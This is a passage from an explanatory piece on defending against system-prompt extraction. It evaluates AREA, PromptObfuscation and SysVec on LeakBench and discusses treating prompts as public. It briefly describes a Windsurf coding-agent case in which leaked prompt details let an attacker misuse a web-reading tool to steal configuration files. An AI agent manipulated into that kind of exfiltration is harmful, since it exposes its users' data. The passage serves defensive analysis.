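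AREA did worst when the researchers selected the attacker's best queries by comparing the replies with the true prompt. After 90 rounds, embedding similarity reached about 0.67, similar to what a defensive instruction alone scored on LeakBench. The replies mostly paraphrased the prompt rather than copying it. A real attacker couldn't select queries this way, so the result is closer to a worst case. Adjusting the weight on answer quality restored some protection.

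### Treating the system prompt as public

A developer can also write a system prompt that would do little harm if it leaked. OWASP accordingly advises keeping credentials out of the prompt and not relying on the prompt for security. Anthropic and xAI publish some of their system prompts. Zheng and colleagues describe Grok's disclosure of its instructions as a design choice, not a vulnerability, and argue that "prompt secrecy is not achievable with current technology."

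The case for fixing the underlying weakness rather than hiding the prompt is strongest when the leaked text is dangerous only because something else is poorly protected. Yang and colleagues cite a vulnerability in Windsurf, a coding agent, where an attacker could use leaked details to misuse a web-reading tool and steal configuration files. Restricting the tool would have fixed the vulnerability, while hiding the prompt would only have made the attack harder to plan.

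Some instructions need to change before they are safe to publish. The invented hotel assistant from earlier gives a 10% discount to guests who mention a rival hotel. Once that rule leaks, any guest can claim the discount. The hotel could instead issue discount codes and have its booking software check them, so that knowing the rule wouldn't be enough to get the discount.

This approach doesn't help much when the instructions are the product. PromptObfuscation and SysVec also kept leakage very low on LeakBench, so the claim that secrecy is impossible seems too strong. Models using these defences gave worse answers, but some developers might accept that to protect a valuable prompt.

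Many developers can't use defences that require access to a model's internals. Training a model requires access to its weights, and AREA, PromptObfuscation and SysVec generally need control over its internal inputs or layers. A developer who rents a closed model through an API can usually only add instructions, filter messages and remove copied text from replies.
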